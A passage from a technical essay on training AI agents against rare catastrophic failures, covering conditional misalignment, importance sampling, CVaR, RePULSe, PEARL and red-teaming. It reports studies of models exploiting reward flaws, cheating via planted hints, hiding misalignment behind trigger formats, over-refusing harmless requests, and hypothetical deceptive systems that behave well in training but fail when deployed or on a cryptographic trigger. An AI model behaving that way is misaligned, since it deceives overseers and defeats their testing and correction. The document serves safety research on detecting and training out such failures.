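The discussion under the essay was about whether a capable AI system would have such a common element. A commenter argued that a system able to cause an existential catastrophe must be very good at generalising, since it could not have learned from an earlier one, and so would also handle unfamiliar cases well. People often do a new task with few mistakes after a short explanation, or at least know when they are likely to fail. The commenter also gave the main counterargument, that a system might generalise its abilities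 well but its motives badly. Wentworth agreed that this was roughly the right objection, because knowing what people want is different from acting on it. He still saw a strong chance that good prediction would be enough in practice, but he worried that nobody has a model of when it would stop being enough.

### Whether an agent that avoids harm needs special training

A general aversion to harm would be a common element of this kind. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) models catastrophic failure by assuming that a judge can recognise a catastrophe in any record of what an agent observed and did. The task is to train an agent that never causes a catastrophe. Christiano thinks algorithms for this could be an important part of AI alignment.

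In the comments on the 2019 repost of *Learning with catastrophes*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that such training was necessary. A corrigible agent helps people stay in control of it and correct its mistakes, and he thought even one of low ability would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice. He supported research on stronger guarantees, but thought corrigibility alone could still be a reasonable aim if they proved too difficult or expensive.

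Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a trainer may need the special training to get a corrigible agent in the first place. Without it, training could produce an agent that looks corrigible on every training input and then uses its intelligence for some other goal after deployment. Shah accepted this.

The reply is that a model that showed an aversion to harm in training may not have it everywhere, even if the aversion would prevent failures that training never sampled. For the support agent, the conclusion therefore depends on why it fails. If the agent deletes data because it misunderstood a command, a real wish to avoid harm would make it check more carefully. But if that wish disappears when the customer names look real, the agent no longer has that reason to check.

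Shah also asked how the judge would define a catastrophe. If it considered only outcomes, no policy would pass in an environment that produces a catastrophe whatever the agent does. The judge therefore has to assess whether the agent made a terrible decision on observations it could reasonably be expected to handle. Another commenter pointed out that an agent trained never to let any catastrophe happen would spend much of its effort foreseeing and preventing disasters instead of doing its job. An aversion strong enough to cover everything can have this side effect, and experiments on refusals have found a simple version of it.

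### Safety training that did not reach agentic work

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct evidence that correction does not spread easily, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic. Models in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline had learned to exploit flaws in their scoring, and this led to misbehaviour well beyond the original cheating. Anthropic then gave them safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* reports that the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

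The study is evidence that behaviour spreads between tasks, since the cheating led to misconduct that nobody had trained, but the correction spread less far. The kind of correction seems to matter, because *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) lists more varied safety training among the remedies that worked in the cheating study.

Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar pattern on a small scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Earlier work had found that this makes models give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained the model on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When a system prompt told it to answer the same questions as a Python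 string, a format resembling the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the earlier rate, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The chat training also lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt, so the correction spread to prompts with the trigger, but some misalignment remained that the standard questions could not detect. Mixing the two kinds of data, instead of training on them in sequence, produced a much wider gap between the rates on the standard questions and with the coding prompt. With 90% insecure code and 10% chat data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 25% of the time with the coding prompt.

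These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, so they may exaggerate the problem for policy gradient training. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. Under the same prompt, it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When trained on its own answers, it also gave no misaligned answers under prompts that resembled or contradicted the training prompt. Training on a model's own outputs seems to weaken such triggers, but it did not do so for every model tested.

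Safety training can also last when done in the agentic setting itself. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained tool-using agents first on safety and then on helpfulness, and found that most of the safety remained. He used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers rather than from freshly sampled episodes. Safer agents were consistently less helpful across all his training runs.

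### When reinforcement learning can reward harm

Eshuijs and colleagues tested on-policy training directly, but their question was whether earlier safety training survives it. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. The reward was the simulated user's satisfaction, and half of the users preferred answers that encouraged a harmful plan or echoed their political views. A model could also earn a high reward safely, for example by asking thoughtful questions.

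When acting as therapists, most of the larger models learned little harmful behaviour. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training, not size, protected the larger models. Safety training had made harmful answers improbable, so GRPO seldom sampled and reinforced them, just as it seldom samples and penalizes a rare severe failure.

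This protection depended on the setting, even though the safety training was the same. Larger models exploited users less in the therapy setting, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. The correlation was +0.81 when the model was a general assistant giving advice on similar problems, and +0.72 on political questions. Adding a line or two to the prompt to tell the general assistant that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation.

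The difference between the models did not show in their initial behaviour. Three of the Qwen models started the therapy setting with no measurable tendency to exploit the vulnerable users, but the one with 4 billion parameters ended up more exploitative than the two smaller models in its family. Each run sampled only about 3,000 answers. Training can still bring out a behaviour that is absent from the first samples, so its absence is weak evidence that earlier training removed it.

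### Correcting ten known failures

The most encouraging results come from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The best method for each failure also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost all of them also appeared in conversations where another model invented new scenarios.

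Chen and colleagues required each unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks used for optimisation, but with different material. They explain that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are separate mechanisms, and that a fix for one may not work for the other. Their results therefore show that correction spreads to new examples of a known failure, but not whether it spreads to other kinds of failure.

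The sampled failures were also common. Chen and colleagues chose only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9 out of 1, and the average benchmark had about 200 examples. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers would not appear in most of these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an unsolved problem, because the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. Most of the methods used supervised fine-tuning or preference pairs, so the study offers little evidence about policy gradients.

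Its best evidence on what makes correction spread comes from a comparison with narrower training. When the agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, they closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. They closed 2.0% of the gap on one unseen benchmark for the same failure, and on another the model got worse by 11.9% of the gap. Three further teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the others. These results fit the calculation about overlaps, in which sampling many different causes protects against a new one much better than sampling a single cause does.

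The same experiments show that a model can learn too general an aversion. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that did not. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Refusing almost everything extends to failures that were never sampled, but a support agent that refused every database command would be useless.

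Further progress on the sampled failures may also stop helping with the rest. For deception, Chen and colleagues had a model rate behaviour in the invented scenarios from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. One of the least effective methods scored 8.1, a middling one 5.4 and the most effective 5.7. Prompt injection followed a similar pattern. They compared only four methods for each failure, which they say is too few to tell whether the benefit levels off.

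A direct test of spread would leave a whole type of failure out of training. A trainer could penalise the support agent for overwriting files, sending unapproved emails and changing account settings, but never train it on deletions. Comparing the probability of deletions before and after training would then measure the spread. The test would need situations where the original agent was likely enough to delete data for a change to be measurable. Running it with both obviously invented and realistic customers would show whether the correction depended on how real the customers seemed.

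## Sampling failures more often than the policy produces them

If a trainer can't rely on correction spreading to a severe failure, they need examples of the failure itself. The support agent produces one only about once in a million tasks. A proposal distribution is a second source of episodes in which the failure is common, so it can supply examples much faster. It could be a copy of the agent that has learned to misbehave, a simulator with harsher conditions, or the agent itself, started partway into a mistake. All of these produce bad outputs or bad states for inputs the trainer already has.

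### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws episodes from the proposal q and weights each one to correct for how much more or less often q produces it than the policy π does. The weight and the resulting estimate of the failure rate are

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)},\qquad \hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(y_i)\,\mathbb 1[y_i\text{ is a failure}]$$

Suppose the policy deletes data once in a million tasks and the proposal does so half the time.

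| | Safe command | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| Proposal's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 2 | 0.000002 |

In 1,000 episodes from the proposal, about 500 end in a deletion. Each deletion counts as 0.000002 of a failure, so they add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. The relative error after N episodes is 1/√N, so an error of 10% takes 100 episodes from the proposal, compared with 100 million from the policy. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calculates that a failure rate of one in a billion would require 100 billion ordinary samples for the same accuracy.

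The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as the policy. Every weight then equals p, so a single episode gives p exactly. Building this proposal would require already knowing p, but a trainer can approach it in stages with the cross-entropy method. In each round, the trainer samples episodes from the current proposal, selects those that came closest to failure, and adjusts the proposal to make them more likely. The threshold for selection rises each round until the selected episodes are real failures. This requires a graded measure of closeness, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. If a judge reports only whether data was deleted, the trainer can't tell which of the other episodes came closer to failure.

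The same weights can correct a policy gradient. With a penalty of 1,000 points, each deletion sampled from the proposal enters the update with a score of −0.002, and the average update is the same as in on-policy training. In the one-logit model, the failure rate therefore still follows the slow curve for exact gradients and takes 10,000 steps to halve for the first time. Importance sampling reduces the episodes needed for each step from 100 million to about 100, but it does not reduce the number of steps.

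Leaving out the weights makes correction much faster. If each failure cuts the odds of failure by 10%, getting from one in a million to one in a billion takes 70 failures, which the proposal produces in about 140 episodes instead of 10 billion. But training then no longer maximises the average score. A deletion initially counts as if it were 500,000 times as common as it is, and this factor doubles whenever the true rate halves. The judge's false alarms on the proposal's episodes also count for more. A trainer who leaves out the weights therefore has to run ordinary training alongside to keep the policy good at its everyday work.

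### When the proposal misses failures or episodes are long

The weighted estimate is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every failure that the policy can. Suppose the agent deletes data in two ways, each with a probability of one in two million, and the proposal produces only one of them. The estimate then converges to half the true rate, and the error can't be detected from the samples. Training may then eliminate one kind of deletion and leave the other unchanged.

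A proposal that almost never produces one kind of failure can be worse than sampling from the policy directly. If it produces the second kind of deletion once in a billion episodes, that deletion has a weight of 500. Nearly all samples of 1,000 episodes contain no such deletion, but a sample with one gives an estimated failure rate of about 50%. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 25 billion episodes, 250 times as many as direct sampling requires.

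Drawing half of the episodes from the policy itself puts an upper bound on the variance of the estimate. Corso and colleagues describe this as defensive importance sampling. When the trainer calculates weights from the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. In the example, the number of episodes needed falls back to about 100 million, the same as with direct sampling. However, the trainer still has hardly any examples of the second kind of deletion.

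Corso and colleagues also warn that methods that search for individual failures may converge on one kind, such as the most likely or the first they find. To cover more kinds, they trained several proposals together, and they tested this on a simulated controller that balances an inverted pendulum. Variety matters more for training than for measurement, because training doesn't sample any kind of failure that is missing from the proposal.

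Long episodes cause a different problem. The weight of an episode is a product with one factor per action:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{q(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The environment's probabilities cancel out of the weights, so the trainer needs no model of the environment. But small differences between the proposal and the policy multiply across steps. Suppose the agent chooses between two harmless phrasings at every step, the policy picks each half the time, and the proposal picks one of them 55% of the time. These choices have nothing to do with deletions, but they still add noise to the weights.

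| Actions per episode | Episodes needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 100 |
| 100 | About 450 |
| 1,000 | About 4.6 million |
| 2,000 | About 100 billion |

At 2,000 actions, the proposal needs about a thousand times as many episodes as the policy would, even though half of its episodes contain a deletion. A proposal should therefore copy the policy's behaviour except where the failure happens. According to earlier work discussed in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), weighting the states an agent visits, rather than whole episodes, can also cut the variance substantially.

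### Making dangerous conditions more common

Some rare failures begin with an event outside the agent. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied events such as a failed network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. They assumed a simulator in which the trainer can change how often the event happens. If the event's true probability is ε and the simulator uses a higher probability ε̂, each transition into a rare-event state gets the weight ε/ε̂, and every other transition gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂).

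The algorithm starts with ε̂, the simulated probability of the rare event, at one half and adjusts it until the event's share of the samples matches its share of the expected score. The more severe the event, the more often the simulator should produce it. Suppose a storage fault strikes one task in a million and loses 1,000 points, while the other tasks earn 0.8 points on average. The fault lowers the average score by 0.001 points, so the algorithm would simulate it in about one task in 800. If the fault lost a million points, the algorithm would simulate it in more than half of the tasks.

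Frank and colleagues used the method to estimate how good a fixed policy is, not to improve it. They also assumed that the agent's actions don't affect whether the event happens, which excludes an agent that chooses to delete data. Zhao and colleagues describe this method and one from a 2017 paper by Ciosek and Whiteson as using proposal distributions that reduce the noise in an estimate of the ordinary average score.

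Christiano recommends something similar when the stakes vary greatly between decisions. The trainer samples high-stakes decisions more often and divides their rewards by the same factor, so their contribution to the total stays the same. Suppose one support task in 10,000 gives the agent access to the live database, and the agent deletes data in 1% of those tasks, with a penalty of 1,000 points. The trainer can make such tasks one in ten and divide their rewards by 1,000. A deletion then occurs about once in 1,000 training tasks instead of once in a million, and each carries a penalty of 1 point, small enough to avoid the reward caps and gradient limits that distort a penalty of 1,000.

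This works only if the trainer can recognise a high-stakes decision before the agent makes it. Even then, learning is hard if such decisions are so rare that few distinct examples exist. Christiano expects simulations to be especially useful in that case, but doubts that anyone really knows how to handle it.

### Optimising the worst share of episodes

Another approach keeps the policy's own episodes but trains only on the worst of them. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return of the worst share α of episodes. With α = 5%, a policy's CVaR is its average over its worst one in 20. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual estimate of its gradient from N episodes:

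$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[R_i\le \hat q_\alpha]\,\big(R_i-\hat q_\alpha\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here q̂ is the return that separates the worst fraction α of the batch from the rest. Training discards episodes with returns above q̂, which is about 380 episodes in a batch of 400 with α = 5%. The estimator in Liu and Feng's curse-of-rarity theorem also discards most episodes, but those carry no useful signal, whereas CVaR can discard episodes that the policy would have learned from.

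CVaR with α set to 5% would train the support agent on its worst 5% of episodes, which would hardly ever include a deletion. The agent scores 0 on one task in five, so the cutoff is 0, and every episode at the cutoff has an advantage of exactly zero. A batch without a deletion therefore produces no update. In a batch that contains one, CVaR multiplies the effect of the penalty by 20, but it doesn't make the policy produce deletions more often. Setting α to one in a million would restrict the objective to deletions, but training would then discard 999,999 of every million episodes.

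Greenberg and colleagues use the term "tail barrier" for a set of worst returns that are all tied. They prove that if the worst 25% of episodes tie and training uses only the worst 5% (α) of each 400-episode batch, it has less than a one in ten million chance of getting past the barrier within a million updates. They call this "blindness to success" because the policy may already be finding better strategies in episodes that the optimiser discards.

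One example is a maze in which the shortest route passes a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard takes an average of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The short route has the higher average return, but a longer route has the better CVaR. Standard CVaR training, which learns only from the worst episodes, fails to learn the longer route because those episodes either meet the guard or never reach the goal.

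Their method first trains on all episodes, then gradually narrows to the worst ones. Meanwhile, a cross-entropy sampler makes difficult conditions more common, for example by raising the chance that a guard appears in a maze. They prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction α of episodes would cut the gradient's variance to at most α times its usual value, which makes up for the discarded episodes. In maze navigation, driving and the allocation of computer servers, the combined method learned faster than standard CVaR training and reached higher returns, both on average and in the tail. The trainer must be able to control some of the conditions, so the method is better suited to failures that depend on the situation than to those caused by a rare action in an ordinary situation.

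Other proposals try to waste fewer samples. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps high-return episodes but caps their returns, and reports better results than existing methods on standard risk benchmarks. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable part, because an agent may need to avoid risk only in some states. The mixture learned cautious behaviour in tasks where other methods failed to learn a reasonable policy. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that both parts of the mixture are trained to get high rewards, so neither learns to produce the bad outputs that training needs.

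### RePULSe and its learned proposal

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe to produce those outputs. It trains a second language model as the proposal and adds a term to the ordinary policy gradient that makes bad outputs less likely. For each prompt, the policy moves in the direction

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

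The first term is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. In the second, λ sets the strength of the extra push, and σ is a target distribution that favours outputs with a low reward r:

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\omega\,r(x,y)}$$

A larger ω tilts the target further towards bad outputs. If a bad output scores 10 points below a good one and ω is 1.4, the tilt multiplies the odds of the bad output by about 1.2 million. A bad output that the policy produces once in a million samples then makes up about half of the target. The target also includes the policy's own probability, so it gives more weight to bad outputs that the policy is relatively likely to produce, and it changes as the policy learns.

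RePULSe cannot sample exactly from the target distribution σ, so each training step approximates it. The proposal generates several outputs, and each gets a weight equal to its unnormalised target value divided by its probability under the proposal. RePULSe rescales the weights to sum to one and uses them to average the outputs' contributions to the policy update. It avoids the slow correction of ordinary importance sampling because the weights correct towards the target rather than the policy.

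The proposal learns alongside the policy, with a loss that heavily penalises it for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. Zhao and colleagues chose this loss to cover many kinds of bad output, even if that meant sampling some harmless ones. They also tried a target containing only outputs below a reward threshold. This target performed worse, probably because the proposal learns nothing when no sample falls below the threshold.

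In the one-logit model, once the failure is rare enough to make up only a small part of the target, the extra term acts like a very large penalty, about 1.2 million times λ with the numbers above. The failure rate then still falls as 1/t, but from a much lower level. Setting such a penalty directly would produce no updates for a long time and then one enormous jump. Sampling from the proposal replaces this jump with many small updates, provided the proposal has learned to produce the failure.

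Zhao and colleagues first tested the idea in a setting where they could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its outputs to two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output was bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training with RLOO or PPO lowered the probability of bad outputs early on but made little progress after that. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training, to a much lower level. Despite this difference, all the methods earned nearly the same average reward.

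The larger tests used two small chat models and 20,000 prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and attempts to provoke bad answers. A learned reward model scored the answers.

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Score that counted as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
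| Repeated training runs | 10 | 5 |

In both tests, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad answers. With the smaller model, the advantage appeared where that share was already low. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated prompt endings, although Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on only ten prompts. It did better than a version that used the policy as its own proposal and another that changed the rewards to punish low scores more, which suggests that the benefit came partly from the learned proposal and not only from a stronger penalty.

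The tests were too small to show whether training had removed a one-in-a-million failure. Even if none of a model's 50,000 test answers had been bad, its true rate of bad answers could still have been about six in 100,000. The same reward model supplied the training signal and decided which test answers were bad, so the results are weak evidence about harmful answers that it scores too highly. Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading answers, and set them low enough to exclude most false alarms.

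At each step, RePULSe draws one set of samples from the policy and another from the proposal, which roughly doubles the computation. In the main comparisons, every method had the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy. It still did better, but probably because training was close to convergence, so the other methods gained little from their extra updates. Zhao and colleagues had used fairly strong KL penalties to get close to convergence with limited computing power. With weaker penalties, RePULSe beat ordinary methods trained for the same two passes through the prompts, but did far worse than those trained for four passes.

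They also expect the proposal to have more difficulty when the original model is already well trained, because such a model produces few bad outputs to learn from. A developer facing a rare severe failure is in this situation. A graded reward may still lead the proposal from mildly bad outputs to severe ones. But if the judge gives every task without a deletion the same score, the scores can't guide the proposal toward a deletion until it happens to produce one. RePULSe has not yet been tested on a frontier model or on long agent tasks.

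The proposal is dangerous because the method trains it to do harm. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal could cause serious damage if someone stole or released it.

### Starting episodes partway into a failure

A trainer can also start episodes closer to the failure, without changing the policy's probabilities. Suppose a deletion takes three steps, each with a 1% chance of following the one before, so the agent completes all three once in a million tasks. If episodes start after the first step, the deletion happens once in 10,000 episodes, and if they start after the second, once in 100. Making the last step a hundred times less likely makes the whole sequence a hundred times less likely, even if the first two steps stay as common. Starting closer doesn't help when the deletion is a single unlikely command with no earlier step towards it.

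Earlier work in reinforcement learning has restarted agents from states where they do badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, RARE, that keeps an archive of states from past episodes. RARE regularly tests the agent from each archived state and estimates how far it falls short of the best possible result. Training then concentrates on the states with the largest shortfall, but still includes the original starting states so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle them. On a simulated racetrack, the trained agent reached the goal 74% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary training and 65% for Go-Explore, an exploration method that also restores states. RARE uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, so these results are only indirect evidence about policy gradients.

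*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to GRPO. Its method, PEARL, first collects bad answers from the model that needs correction. At each update, it cuts some of these answers off at random points and has the current policy continue from there. It also samples answers from the original prompt. As in Samanta and colleagues' resets, GRPO compares continuations from the same starting point and trains only on the tokens that the current policy wrote. The policy therefore learns to recover from a mistake it has begun.

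They tested PEARL on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One fault was cheating on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The exploit rate is the share of questions where the model answers correctly without the hint but gives the planted wrong answer with it. The table shows averages over three training runs, with accuracy on questions without a hint in brackets.

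| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 70.3% (45.5%) | 71.9% (46.8%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% (57.2%) | 3.9% (47.4%) |
| GRPO | 6.6% (56.1%) | 74.8% (25.1%) |
| GRPO after brief supervised fine-tuning | 7.2% (56.0%) | 1.3% (40.8%) |
| PEARL | 2.0% (58.7%) | 1.6% (49.7%) |

Plain GRPO did not remove the cheating in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy without hints fell by almost half, and the model correctly answered only 1.3% of questions that had a misleading hint. The researchers attribute this to too little useful variation among the sampled answers, since a model that has learned to cheat may produce too few good ones. Brief supervised fine-tuning on correct answers prevented the collapse, but accuracy was still lower than with PEARL.

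The comparison between GRPO and PEARL on this task is imperfect because PEARL used up to three times as many sampled answers and the two methods handled some wrong answers differently. If an answer was wrong but did not follow the hint, GRPO gave it a reward of −0.2, better than the −1 for cheating, so GRPO could reinforce an ordinary wrong answer over a cheating one. PEARL left such answers out.

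A low exploit rate can also hide damage to the model's accuracy. Gradient-ascent unlearning, which lowers the probability of recorded bad answers, cut the exploit rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. RePULSe similarly lowers the probability of bad outputs, and depends on its ordinary reward term to keep the policy useful.

The other fault was much broader. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned. With brief supervised fine-tuning first, GRPO lowered this rate to 3.15% and PEARL lowered it to 1.02%. Without the fine-tuning, the rates were only 0.25% and 0.13%. The last two rates differ by about one answer in a test of 800, so the immediate results do not show that PEARL was better than plain GRPO here.

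PEARL's advantage was clearer when He and colleagues tried to bring the behaviour back. After further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, 1.67% of the PEARL model's answers were misaligned, compared with 6.28% for GRPO and 14.82% for supervised fine-tuning. In this comparison, PEARL and GRPO both came after brief fine-tuning. In a separate test, GRPO used as many sampled answers as PEARL, and after the same retraining 1.50% of the GRPO model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. The same model provided the reward and judged the main results, but other judges also found the PEARL model the least misaligned after retraining.

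The correction was less durable for cheating. After training on 2,000 examples of the original cheating, the exploit rate on GPT-OSS-20B rose to 21.8% with PEARL, about 35% with supervised fine-tuning and 36% with GRPO. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples also raised the rates, to 4.1%, 11.1% and 12.4% respectively.

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes did better than PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, it withstood the 2,000 cheating examples better, although the two were about equal after 500. He and colleagues suggest that supervised examples work well against a narrow fault because they can show the correct response to the exact trigger. Another supervised method trained the model to recover from the same half-finished bad answers by imitating a fixed correction. On a wider set of 48 questions, it left 1.2% of answers misaligned, compared with 1.6% for PEARL. After retraining on 18,000 examples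 of insecure code, however, its rate rose to 12.5%, while PEARL's rose only to 2.0%, so the half-finished answers alone do not explain PEARL's durability.

All these faults were common before correction. An exploit rate of 2% on 200 test questions is only a few questions, so the results don't directly measure rates near one in a million. PEARL also has to find bad answers before it can cut them into starting points. In the cheating experiment, it drew 50 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. A search of that size would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one failure that occurs once in a million answers.

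For a rare failure, the trainer would have to get the starting points elsewhere, for instance from a copy of the agent trained to delete data. That copy may delete data in ways the real agent never would, but the trainer can check this by calculating the real agent's probability of each recorded action. A recorded deletion that the real agent would make once in a million tasks deserves far more attention than one it would make once in a trillion. He and colleagues also warn that bad answers from a single model cover only the kinds of failure that model shows, and they suggest collecting bad answers from several models.

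## Using red-teaming to find the failures to train on

Red-teaming looks for inputs on which the policy itself fails, without changing how the policy responds to any given input. A proposal distribution, by contrast, produces bad outputs to inputs the trainer already has. The red team can be people, models or both, and training the policy on the failures they find is called adversarial training.

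### What a better choice of inputs gains

Suppose the support agent deletes data in one task in a million, but a red team finds tasks on which it does so one time in ten. Collecting 100 deletions then takes about 1,000 episodes instead of 100 million. In the one-logit model with ηC = 0.1, making deletions a thousand times less likely on those tasks takes about 100,000 episodes, whereas the same reduction starting from one in a million takes 10 billion. The search also uses episodes, but even a million would be a small fraction of the number saved.

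The possible gain depends on how the failures are spread across inputs. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails on input x. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* points out that the fastest way to see a failure is to run the agent repeatedly on the input where f is highest. This takes 1/max f episodes on average, while random testing takes 1/p, so the best possible red team is faster than random testing by a factor of

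$$\frac{\max_x f(x)}{p}$$

Red-teaming can find failures up to a million times as often as random testing for policy B, which always fails on one input in a million. It can't beat random testing for policy A, which fails with probability one in a million on every input. The red team chooses the inputs but doesn't control the agent's random choices, and policy A's failures depend on those choices.

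A red team can partly get round this limit by using inputs that no customer would send. A confusing instruction, for example, might raise the probability of a deletion to 10%. Training can make deletions rare after that instruction, but this helps on ordinary tasks only if the correction spreads to them. Cutting the rate from 10% to 0.01% lowers the odds of a deletion after that instruction by a factor of about 1,100. Deletions on ordinary tasks then become about 33 times less likely if the overlap κ between the two situations is 0.5, but only about 2 times less likely if κ is 0.1.

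An input can also cause failures too reliably for GRPO, which needs both good and bad attempts in a group. With eight attempts per task, about 57% of groups contain both when the agent fails 10% of the time, 99% when it fails half the time, and fewer than 1% when it fails 99.9% of the time. A trainer using GRPO should therefore prefer inputs on which the agent fails only sometimes, and use a running-average baseline or supervised examples for the rest.

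### Four conditions for a useful signal

Red-teaming helps correct a severe failure only if the red team can find it, the judge recognises it, training on the cases found also corrects the cases that were missed, and the policy behaves the same in testing as in use.

The failures that a red team misses limit how much training can lower the failure rate. Suppose the failures it finds, plus any others that training on them corrects, make up 90% of deletions in real use. Even perfect training then lowers the deletion rate only tenfold, and a thousandfold reduction requires 99.9%. Some failures may depend on inputs that no search can find. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that waits to fail until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. A red team that cannot solve the puzzle cannot write the input that triggers the failure.

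An imperfect judge is more useful when failures are common. Suppose the judge flags every deletion but also one harmless episode in 1,000. On ordinary tasks, only about 0.1% of the flagged episodes contain a deletion, compared with about 99% on tasks where the agent fails 10% of the time. However, a search for episodes that the judge flags may find the judge's mistakes instead of the agent's. Red-teaming also can't help with failures that the judge always misses. If the agent schedules a job that will delete the data next month, a judge that checks only the current state of the database won't flag the episode.

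Whether training on known failures also corrects unknown ones depends mostly on whether they share a cause. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, researchers restarted fully trained agents from the positions that had led to failures during training. One agent, which controlled a simulated humanoid, no longer failed from any of those positions but still fell from others, so it would have passed a test that reused only the known failures.

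Policy C does not meet the condition about behaviour under test, because even the right request will not trigger a deletion if the red team uses obviously invented customer names. Daniel Ziegler led adversarial training at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In an interview with Filan (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*), he described two ways a deceptive system could get through training. It could wait for a clear sign that it was in real use, or fail at random so rarely that training would probably never sample a failure.

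A system that fails at random behaves the same under test as in use. Red-teaming can miss its failures even if the system can't recognise tests, because the failures are rare actions that no choice of inputs makes more common.

### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes makes the search for failures part of training. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each episode. A judge can assess made-up records as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent does any real work. During real episodes, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

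The model has two measures of a training method, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. The aim is to earn about as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. The model assumes that some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever the environment does.

If the trainer can use the judge without limit, it can run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If this produces a catastrophe, the trainer adds the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. For a competent learner, the number of catastrophes found this way is at most the time it needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

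Red-teaming addresses the rarity of failures by supplying more of them to train on, not by increasing the penalty for each one. The penalty is 1 point, no larger than the reward for a good episode, so reward caps and gradient limits do little to weaken the method.

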